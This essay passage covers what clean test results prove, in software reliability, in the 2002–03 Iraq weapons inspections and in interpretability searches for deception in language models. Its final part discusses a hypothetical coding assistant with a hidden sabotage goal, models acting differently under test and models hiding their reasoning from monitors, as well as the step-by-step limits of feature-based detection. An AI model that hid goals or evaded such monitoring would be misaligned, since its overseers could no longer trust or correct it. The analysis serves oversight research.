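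The second step is to find the worst rate. Let u be the chance that a faulty program passes 1,000 tests. It then has the same chance u of handling the next 1,000 demands, so it does both with probability u². A fault-free program always does both. Since the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a program that has passed handles the next 1,000 is

(1 + u²) / (1 + u)

| Failure rate of a faulty program | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests (u) | Chance that the next 1,000 demands go well |
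|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 83.0% |
| 1 in 1,135 | 41% | 82.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.5% |

A very bad program would have failed the test, and a very good one will probably handle the next 1,000 demands too. The worst case lies in between, at u = √2 − 1, or a 41% chance of handling 1,000 demands without failure. An assessor who starts with a 50% chance of no faults can therefore be at least 82.8% confident that the program will handle the next 1,000 demands, whatever the assessor believes about faulty programs. The minimum is 97% if the starting chance is 90%, and 48% if it is 10%.

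The minimum falls toward the assessor's original probability of no faults as the future period gets longer, so it is more useful when the test is long compared with the program's working life. After 1,000 clean tests, a reactor protection system that will face only 100 real demands has at least a 97% chance of handling them all, even if the assessor initially gave it only a 50% chance of having no faults.

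Priors that look cautious can give much more optimistic results. Suppose the assessor treats every failure rate of a faulty program as equally likely, which implies that faulty programs fail on half of all demands on average. Such programs would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so a clean record is very strong evidence that the program has no faults, and the calculated chance that it handles the next 1,000 demands without failure is 99.95%.

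The worst-case prior for one question may be too optimistic for another. The prior that gives 82.8% implies a 71% chance that the program has no faults. But the assessor can't claim 71%, because a faulty program might fail so rarely that it would almost certainly pass the test too. In the worst case, the chance that the program has no faults is still 50%.

### Stating more than one belief

An assessor may be willing to state a belief about the failure rate itself. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1%, because there is a 1% chance that the program exceeds that limit, and it could then fail every time. After 50 clean demands, the worst case is 0.057%. With this belief alone, it can never fall below 0.05%, because the worst prior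 puts all of the 99% at the limit of one in 2,000. If the assessor also gives a 90% chance that the program has no faults, the worst case falls to 0.003% after 1,000 clean demands.

Bishop and colleagues took their question from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The designers wanted its protection software to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a separate, simpler protection system that did not use software. The regulators accepted this weaker figure, and later tests supported it. Requiring less of the software seems more reliable than looking for a prior that would justify the original figure.

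Researchers had solved many special cases of conservative inference separately. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting how a program will perform on future demands. The assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and give each a probability. The most pessimistic prior that fits these probabilities puts each range's probability at a single point, usually one end of the range. The solution also covers programs that have failed some of their tests.

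An example shows how much the unstated details of a prior can matter. Suppose engineers want about 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If they treat all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Now suppose they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits these probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many. It puts nearly all the probability at a failure rate of about one in 4,200, which is slightly too high for the target and hard to distinguish from an acceptable rate by testing.

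A program that has failed once has a fault, so the probability that it has no faults drops to zero. If the assessor had stated only that probability, the worst-case chance that the program will handle any future demands without failing is also zero. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as a sign that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to support a claim. To claim anything after a failure, the assessor needs evidence beforehand that even a faulty program would probably fail rarely.

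Conservative inference removes one source of false confidence, but the assessor still has to justify the probabilities they state. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at similar programs made in the same way. Nobody can be certain that those programs were fault-free, but the method still works if they probably had no faults or failed only very rarely. A larger obstacle is that few organisations collect the data. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed experiments to test whether this approach to certification works in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014).

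### Do the tests resemble use?

All these calculations assume that each kind of input occurs as often in the tests as in real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Suppose a fault affects only landings in strong crosswinds, which make up 1% of real landings but 0.01% of the tests. A hundred thousand tests then include about 10 such landings, so they provide as much evidence about this fault as 1,000 real landings. If the tests include no strong crosswinds, they cannot reveal the fault. Tests of AI models can be unrepresentative in another way, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

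The formulas also treat tests as independent. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second receives ten million inputs in under 12 days, but each input is nearly the same as the one before. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can greatly change the results.

Simulation makes long tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give one death in 10^10 miles as a possible target for self-driving cars. By the rule of three, showing that this target has been met would take 3 × 10^10 miles without a death. By then, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, less than a thousandth of that distance. It had also simulated more than 10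 billion miles, about a third of the distance, but simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulated roads and drivers behave like real ones.

Even a small doubt about the tests puts a floor under the expected failure rate that is too high for the most demanding targets, as rare memory errors did for the encryption software. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the tests left out something important, and the program would then fail once in 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate is at least one failure in 10^8 hours, which is ten times the aviation target.

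## Weapons inspections in Iraq and problems that are being hidden

A government with a secret weapons programme can move equipment, falsify records and frighten witnesses before inspectors arrive, whereas a fault in a reactor's software stays in place. A clean inspection may therefore mean only that the government has hidden the programme well. Foreign governments made mistakes in both directions over Iraq. In 1990 they underestimated a large nuclear programme that they had not detected. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly to remove weapons that inspectors had not found and that did not exist.

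### What the earlier inspections missed

Iraq began a formal uranium enrichment programme soon after 1980. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that Iraq had declared. In November 1990 they found no sign that Iraq had diverted fuel from its civil reactors. That finding was apparently correct, but the inspection did not cover Iraq's secret sites.

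American analysts also gave too much weight to finding nothing, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a panel that the US president set up after the 2003 invasion. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been working on several enrichment methods and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

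The UN Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors much wider powers. The IAEA had evidence of the enrichment programme within months. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the other weapons. Iraq told the commission that ten people had done some defensive biological research. UNSCOM did not believe this, partly because Iraq could not account for all its growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply.

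The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq changed its account. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme but denied putting biological agents into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the banned weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

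Kamel's account supported both sides of the later argument. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had concealed its main centrifuge site and was still hiding blueprints and two missile launchers. But he also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons and that the inspectors were "very effective".

Analysts seem to have taken Iraq's deception more seriously than its disarmament. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) presents an internal CIA review, which found that analysts had spent too little time on the idea that Iraq had changed, and that by the end of 1995 Iraq's statements were mostly accurate.

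### Four months of clean results

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. By March 2003, the IAEA had made 237 inspections at 148 sites. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, had made 731 at 411 sites, including 88 that nobody had inspected before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the UN Security Council at its *4768th meeting* (2003) that inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes and no significant quantities of banned items, apart from a missile that exceeded the permitted range. He added that weapons might still exist, because Iraq had not accounted for many items, but that it was wrong to conclude that something existed just because it was unaccounted for.

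The IAEA was somewhat more confident. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency estimated that it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, which would still have left some uncertainty.

In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their joint estimate also said that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The agencies had been right about the missiles, and UNMOVIC had already supervised the destruction of 50 of them. But Iraq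 had declared these missiles itself, so their destruction is little evidence of how well the inspectors could find hidden weapons.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose that before an inspection there is a 30% chance that a country has an open programme, which it makes little effort to conceal, a 30% chance that it has a hidden one and a 40% chance that it has none. The inspection would miss an open programme 10% of the time and a hidden one 80% of the time. Inspectors check every alarm, so a country without a programme always gets a clean result.

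| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a clean result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open programme | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 4% |
| Hidden programme | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 36% |
| No programme | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |

The products add up to 0.67. The probability of a hidden programme has risen from 30% to 36%, but the probability of any programme has fallen from 60% to 40%.

To see when this happens, write o, h and n for the three priors, in the order of the table, and a and m for the chances that the inspection misses an open and a hidden programme. The posterior for a hidden programme is hm/(oa + hm + n). This is larger than h if m is larger than the denominator, which is the overall chance of a clean result. Moving hm to the other side and replacing 1 − h with o + n gives

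m > (oa + n) / (o + n)

The right-hand side is the chance of a clean result if there is no hidden programme. In the example, this is 0.43/0.70, or 61%. Because m is higher, at 80%, a clean result raises the probability of a hidden programme. But it lowers the total probability of a programme as long as the inspectors have any chance of finding either kind.

A hidden programme becomes more likely after the clean inspection only because an open one becomes so unlikely. The odds of a hidden programme against no programme at all fall from 3:4 before the inspection to 3:5 after it. A second clean result of the same kind, with independent misses, would lower the probability of a hidden programme to 32%, and a third to 28%, because an open programme would already be almost ruled out.

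### Rumsfeld's argument

In January 2003 the inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no "smoking gun". Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, responded that the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation" (US Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing 15 Jan Rumsfeld And Gen. Myers*, 2003).

Rumsfeld had serious reasons to distrust the clean results. He said Iraq had designed its programmes to continue during inspections, and that inspectors had succeeded in the past by talking to defectors and other insiders, not by "running around peeking under every rock". Blix's figures partly support this, since Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed. Iraq had also lied about destroying weapons. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own engines.

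If inspectors would almost always miss a hidden programme, a clean inspection is little evidence that none exists. Cooperation might be a better test. A country that has disarmed has good reason to open its files and let its scientists speak freely, and Iraq was not doing so. Inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. Rumsfeld therefore put the burden of proof on Iraq, and Blix agreed that Iraq had to produce the missing items or convincing evidence that they were gone.

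Poor cooperation is stronger evidence of hidden weapons if a disarmed country would be unlikely to behave that way. If a country with a hidden programme would behave like Iraq 90% of the time and a disarmed one 60% of the time, the behaviour multiplies the odds of a hidden programme by 1.5. In the example, that would raise them from 3:5 to 9:10, more than undoing the effect of the clean inspection. But a disarmed Iraq might well have behaved this way. It had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without telling the inspectors, which made its claims very hard to verify, and its scientists had reason to fear talking privately with foreigners.

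The burden of proof is separate from the probability. Someone could reasonably say that a 40% chance of a weapons programme is too high to ignore. That would be a reason to act, but the action could be another three months of inspections.

Stephens treats Rumsfeld's better-known earlier remark, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, as a comment on the inspectors' failure to find weapons, but dates it to June 2002, when there had been no inspectors in Iraq for more than three years. The remark was fairer then than it would have been in March 2003, after inspections had resumed.

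### When every result supports the theory

Rumsfeld's inference from the clean result is correct for someone already certain that Iraq had weapons. If the programme must be either open or hidden, and both are equally likely beforehand, a clean inspection raises the probability of a hidden one to 89%. Searchers for Flight 447 could reason this way because they knew the wreck existed, whereas the question in Iraq was whether there were any weapons.

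The WMD Commission thinks that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq still had weapons, given its history, but that this suspicion "hardened into a presumption". Some analysts then took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had shown to inspectors in 1996, but the CIA called the rocket explanation a likely "cover story". The CIA also suggested that it had so little information about Iraq's programmes partly because Iraq was good at hiding them.

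This reasoning is flawed because a find would also have counted as evidence of a programme. In the three-hypothesis example, the inspectors have a 33% chance of finding something, which would raise the probability of a programme to 100%. They have a 67% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 40%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 60%. Anyone who would still say 60% after a clean result should have said 73% before the inspection.

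As with missed cracks, a clean result makes it more likely that a hidden programme, if there is one, is well hidden. Suppose the 30% for a hidden programme consists of 10% for one that these inspections can never find and 20% for one that they miss 70% of the time. The average miss probability is still 80%. After many clean results, only the perfectly hidden programme and no programme remain, at 20% and 80%, double their starting probabilities of 10% and 40%. Clean results can't make a perfectly hidden programme more likely relative to no programme. Analysts ignore this limit when they assume more skilful concealment after each clean result without lowering the probability that there is anything to conceal.

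A clean result would be evidence for a weapons programme only if inspectors were more likely to find something suspicious in an innocent country than in a guilty one. That could happen if an innocent country left old shells and suspicious papers lying around while a guilty one cleared everything away. But Iraq had not cleared everything away. In January 2003, for example, inspectors found documents about its old laser enrichment work in a scientist's home.

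According to Global Policy Forum, the Butler Review, Britain's official inquiry into the intelligence, was surprised that nobody had re-evaluated the quality of that intelligence in early 2003 as UNMOVIC kept finding little. The WMD Commission reports that in 2002 American analysts had worried about another surprise like the one in 1991. But inspectors in 1990 had been checking declared material, whereas in 2003 they could go anywhere. The earlier failure was a good reason to doubt inspections of declared material, but a much weaker reason to doubt the 2003 inspections.

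### What makes hiding less credible

A claim that a weapons programme is hidden is less credible if the programme would need many people. The Carnegie Endowment points out that nuclear facilities, unlike chemical or biological ones, tend to be large, expensive, dependent on imports and hard to hide. Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 430 key technical staff from its old nuclear programme. At one biological site in 1988, eight people made botulinum toxin with a single 450-litre fermenter. If each person had an independent 1% chance of giving the secret away, the secret would be kept 92% of the time with eight people and about 1% of the time with 430.

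People who fear the same government do not decide independently whether to talk, so the second figure is far too low. Blix warned that the regime cast doubt on the credibility of every interview. Iraq's large nuclear programme before 1991 also stayed mostly hidden for years.

The number of sites a programme needs matters in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 equally suspicious sites, and inspectors visit 411 of them at random and recognise anything banned that they see. They have a 41% chance of finding a programme that needs one site, but an 80% chance of finding at least part of one that needs three. This assumes that the programme cannot move out before they arrive. If Iraq had known where they were going, the number of visits would have meant little. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it gave no notice of any inspection and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about one in advance.

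US intelligence believed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, almost entirely because of one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. The claim was still partly testable, because a mobile laboratory needs support services, and UNMOVIC looked for places where one could connect to them.

Using several methods makes concealment harder still. Besides visiting sites, the IAEA checked its seals on Iraq's known uranium, sampled air and water, drove radiation detectors about 8,000 km and copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and procurement offices. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei said that inspectors had also visited every building that satellite images showed Iraq had built or altered in the previous four years. Some of these methods were already known to work. The water samples, for example, had revealed radioactive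 isotopes from Iraq's permitted medical use. But a centrifuge workshop that had not yet handled uranium would have left nothing in the rivers to detect.

If a hidden programme had a 60% chance of escaping each of three independent methods, it would escape all three 22% of the time. Using 22% instead of 80% in the three-hypothesis example would lower the chance of any programme after a clean result from 40% to 19%. A government that knows the methods can plan against all of them, so the misses would probably not be independent. But it would have to falsify its purchasing records as well as empty its buildings, and maintain both deceptions for as long as the inspections lasted. ElBaradei argued that intrusive inspections could establish, even without a country's full cooperation, whether it had a nuclear weapons programme, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*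 (2003).

The clean results before the war were less reliable for chemical and biological weapons, which Iraq could have hidden in less space and with fewer people. The Iraq Survey Group's search provided stronger evidence than another few months of the same inspections would have, because Saddam Hussein's government could no longer move equipment or punish witnesses. The Acronym Institute reported that David Kay, who had led the group for six months, testified in early 2004 that it had found no substantive evidence of stockpiles.

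## Searching a neural network for dangerous features

Researchers who search an AI model for deception can record every number it computes, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. If they find no sign of deception, there may be none, or it may be in the numbers they can't interpret. Inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, could read the documents they found but could not be sure that Iraq had shown them everything.

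### How the search works

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers in turn adds to these numbers. The numbers, called activations, are hard to interpret one at a time, so researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as sarcasm or the Golden Gate Bridge. A common theory is that a network can represent more features than there are numbers in the list because the patterns can overlap slightly.

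Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rebuilds each list of activations x from a long list of candidate features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is zero or a positive number for how active that feature is on this token. If every pattern has length one, training minimises the average of

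(length of the error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

An AI model then labels each feature by reading passages that activate the feature and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, for sudden betrayal, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. To test a label, they set the feature to an unusually high value and read Claude's answers. Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user when the secrecy feature was set to five times its normal maximum.

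A model trained on novels and news needs the concept of betrayal, so finding a feature for it does not show that the model is treacherous. It matters when the feature is active. In one test, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although it cannot do this. Just before the answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

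### Five steps to a detection

Suppose a coding assistant has a hidden goal. Whenever the user works for a certain company, it puts a security flaw in the code. The search detects this only if five things all go well.

| What has to happen | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The harmful computation occurs on the tested inputs | No test mentions the company |
| It shows up in the inspected layers | The researchers record the middle layer, but the decision to add the flaw forms later |
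| The autoencoder captures it as a feature | The pattern is too rare for the autoencoder to have learned it |
| The feature gets a correct label | The label is "software companies" |
| Somebody notices | The label is correct, but nobody looks at it |

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, the effective sensitivity is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The first three steps determine whether the problem is anywhere the researchers can look, so the coverage is 51%. The last two give a sensitivity of 64% within the area they can search. A clean search would lower a 10% probability of a hidden goal only to 7%. Making one step perfect would raise the effective sensitivity to 41%, and reaching 90% would require about a 98% chance of success at every step.

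The multiplication is correct only if each 80% is the chance of success when the earlier steps have succeeded. Averages measured separately for each step may not meet this condition, because the steps are probably related. A common kind of deception is likely to turn up in the tests, have its own feature and get a recognisable label, while a strange one may fail at every step. Suppose half of all possible hidden goals have a 99% chance at each step and the other half have 61%. The average is still 80%, but the search would now find 52% of the goals instead of 33%. However, about 95% of the goals it missed would belong to the difficult half, so a second search of the same kind would find only 13% of the missed goals. Repeated crack inspections become less useful for the same reason.

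A hidden goal may leave several traces, in different conversations or features, and each gives the researchers another chance to find it. But if no test mentions the company, the goal leaves no traces.

### Inputs and layers

The evidence for these probabilities comes mostly from ordinary concepts such as places and chemical elements, and there is hardly any evidence for the choice of inputs. If the company comes up in one conversation in 100,000, a search of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 10% chance of including one that mentions it. Researchers who suspect the company can write tests about it, but they then already know most of what they are looking for.

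Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on general text, with no images and no conversations in the format that Claude uses with people. Many features still worked on both. This is encouraging for finding harmful computation on inputs that differ from the training text, as long as the computation occurs on those inputs.

The researchers examined only the middle layer. Each layer adds to the same list of numbers, so the middle layer contains results from all the earlier layers but none from the later ones. On some prompts, the most influential features described only the input or the coming output, not the reasoning in between. The researchers suspected that this reasoning took place in earlier or later layers.

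### Missing boroughs

A dictionary of features can leave out things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest autoencoder, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Someone who took a missing feature as a sign of missing knowledge would have been wrong about the other 40%.

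More common concepts were much more likely to have their own feature. The researchers checked 100 to 200 each of elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had roughly an even chance of having a feature if its share of the training text was about one divided by the number of working features. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million working features, so the threshold was around one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features to have an even chance.

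In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which the company had found about 30 million. That is 3% of a billion, or about 1% without the dead features. Coverage of hidden goals could be much higher, because autoencoders find common concepts first and a hidden goal might use common ones, such as deception in general. But it might also involve a less common concept, such as sabotaging the code of one particular company.

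A network can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. The coding assistant's hidden goal might similarly appear as one feature for the company and another for security flaws. Both would be unremarkable in a conversation about the company's security, so a researcher who checked labels one at a time would probably pass over them.

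The autoencoders also left part of the activity unexplained. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance, a measure of how much the activations differ from their average. That figure could overstate or understate coverage. A pattern that appears once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the variance, so an autoencoder could miss it and still get a good score. But the unexplained variance could also be mostly noise, or slight errors in the strength of features that the autoencoder did find. To turn the figure into coverage, researchers would have to know what the model uses the unexplained activity for.

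### Labels and what people notice

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the labelled concept was present when a feature was active. For four features with simple meanings, another AI model judged that the passages with the strongest activity all fitted the label. Weaker activity was less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active.

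How much a clean result shows depends on how reliably the feature becomes active when the concept is present. The researchers found this harder to measure than whether the concept is present when the feature is active, because it is difficult to collect fair examples of a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time. An encyclopedia article about the bridge is as easy to detect as an advanced cancer, so this check shows little about how the feature would respond to a passing hint.

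Even a correct label has to attract attention. In another test, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, were among the five with the most influence on the answer, "Sacramento". But they ranked only 97th and 70th by how active they were, so someone reading the ten most active features would have missed both. The researchers found them by estimating how much each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany", the capital of New York. That works well when they know which output to explain. It is less helpful when they are looking for a problem that has not yet affected any output. (They also call this a somewhat cherry-picked example.)

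False alarms make real danger harder to notice. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude how it was feeling, the most active features included ones for AI that threatens humanity, for being trapped and for people who insincerely say they are fine. The researchers caution that this does not imply malicious goals. A model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training made it harmless. People who monitor such features will learn to ignore many of these signals, and may also ignore one that indicates real danger.

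### From autoencoders back to neurons

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how networks work inside, reported negative results from applying them to practical tasks. These results suggest that a dictionary can rebuild most of a model's activity and still fail to give researchers the information they need. In December 2025, the team announced a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues.

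In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, the network's own units. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed pattern to the token's list of numbers. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons because many seemed to do unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

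Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further that October in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that in one open model about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

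This could greatly improve coverage. An autoencoder may have no feature for a London borough, but a list of all the neurons includes everything they compute. The list does leave out other parts of the network, such as the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. Shone and Dunlap also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to search all the layers.

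Inspectors can still miss a dangerous feature if a neuron's label is incomplete or if they don't notice what several neurons represent together. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name John in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label is based on what activates the neuron and does not include John. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can still read the fact, but only by looking at the neurons together.

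There may be a great many neurons to inspect. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same limit. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By comparison, an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features. The comparison is rough, because those features covered only one layer and left out up to 35% of the variance, but reading a large model's neurons is clearly a much bigger job than reading those features.

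Reading only the strong activations would also be risky, because the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text. If the coding assistant's hidden goal affects one token in a million, switching off the neurons responsible would hardly change that average, so those neurons could be among the 92% that seem not to matter.

Understanding 97% of the neurons gives 97% coverage only if a hidden goal is equally likely to involve any of them. If there were a 30% chance that the goal depended on the 3% that nobody understands, coverage would be 70%. A neuron with what Cammarata calls "one main job" may also have smaller ones. Neurons can grow offshoots during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Sabotage could be an offshoot of a neuron correctly labeled "security flaws".

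Tigges and colleagues tested their labels by asking an AI judge to use them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. A good label for the security neuron should help the judge tell insecure code from a recipe, but researchers looking for sabotage need to tell insecure code from an honest explanation of a flaw.

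It is also unclear how far results from open models apply to the leading companies' private models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside those companies can tell, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

Researchers who know what they are looking for may not need a list of labelled units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. But somebody must provide those examples. Templeton and colleagues had not expected a feature for inner conflict to be active when Claude claimed to forget a word, so they would not have trained a classifier for it.

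### How much of the model must people understand?

Amodei argues that looking inside models is essential because their answers are unreliable evidence of whether they are deceptive. Asking a model about its goals is like asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but isn't dependable. Amodei wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

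Nanda, who used to hold a similar view, disagrees in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda accepts that a model would find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers, but argues that interpretability tools also make errors, so people who reject behavioural tests as imperfect should hold interpretability to the same standard. Showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism is harder than finding one, because it means proving a negative. Nanda asks how researchers would know that they had not missed one, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

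A percentage alone cannot answer that question, because the answer depends on where the deceptive mechanism is likely to be. One reply to Nanda's post suggests running only the part of a model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, a deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1% would never operate, so they would not have to find it. This is a good idea in principle, but according to another reply, explanations had so far accounted for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they described. A model rebuilt from the understood part might also carry over hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, or in features that do not quite match their labels.

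Amodei and Nanda are partly talking about different levels of reliability. Detecting "most" problems requires an effective sensitivity above 50%, or about 87% at each of the five steps. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. For the search to provide this alone, each step would need to work 99.98% of the time. From a 10% prior, a clean result would leave a 5.3% probability of a problem at the first level of reliability and 0.01% at the second. The first level seems achievable, at least for problems that resemble known ones, but a method that could not find 40% of London's boroughs is very far from the second. Nanda is therefore probably right about high reliability, though the post expresses less certainty, partly because large numbers of advanced AI researchers might find something better.

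Nanda still thinks interpretability is valuable as one of several defences, because it can catch problems that other methods miss. Those methods include reading the reasoning a model writes out, comparing the answers of several copies, and setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave. How much the internal search adds depends on which failures it shares with them. Suppose the tested inputs have an 80% chance of activating a hidden goal. If they do activate it, behavioural tests find it 60% of the time, and the remaining four steps of the internal search succeed 41% of the time. If the two methods' misses are otherwise unrelated, together they find 61% of hidden goals, compared with 48% for behavioural tests alone. Even if both methods were otherwise perfect, they would find at most 80%, because neither can detect a goal that the tested inputs don't activate.

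Nanda regarded reading a model's written reasoning as an easier gain than interpretability, but this alternative has become weaker since Nanda's post. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey sees this as a reason to monitor activations directly. But Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully decompose networks, and now concentrates on detecting unspoken misbehaviour and tracing its causes. That is closer to Nanda's idea of interpretability as one useful tool than to a complete scan.

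### What internal methods found in 2026

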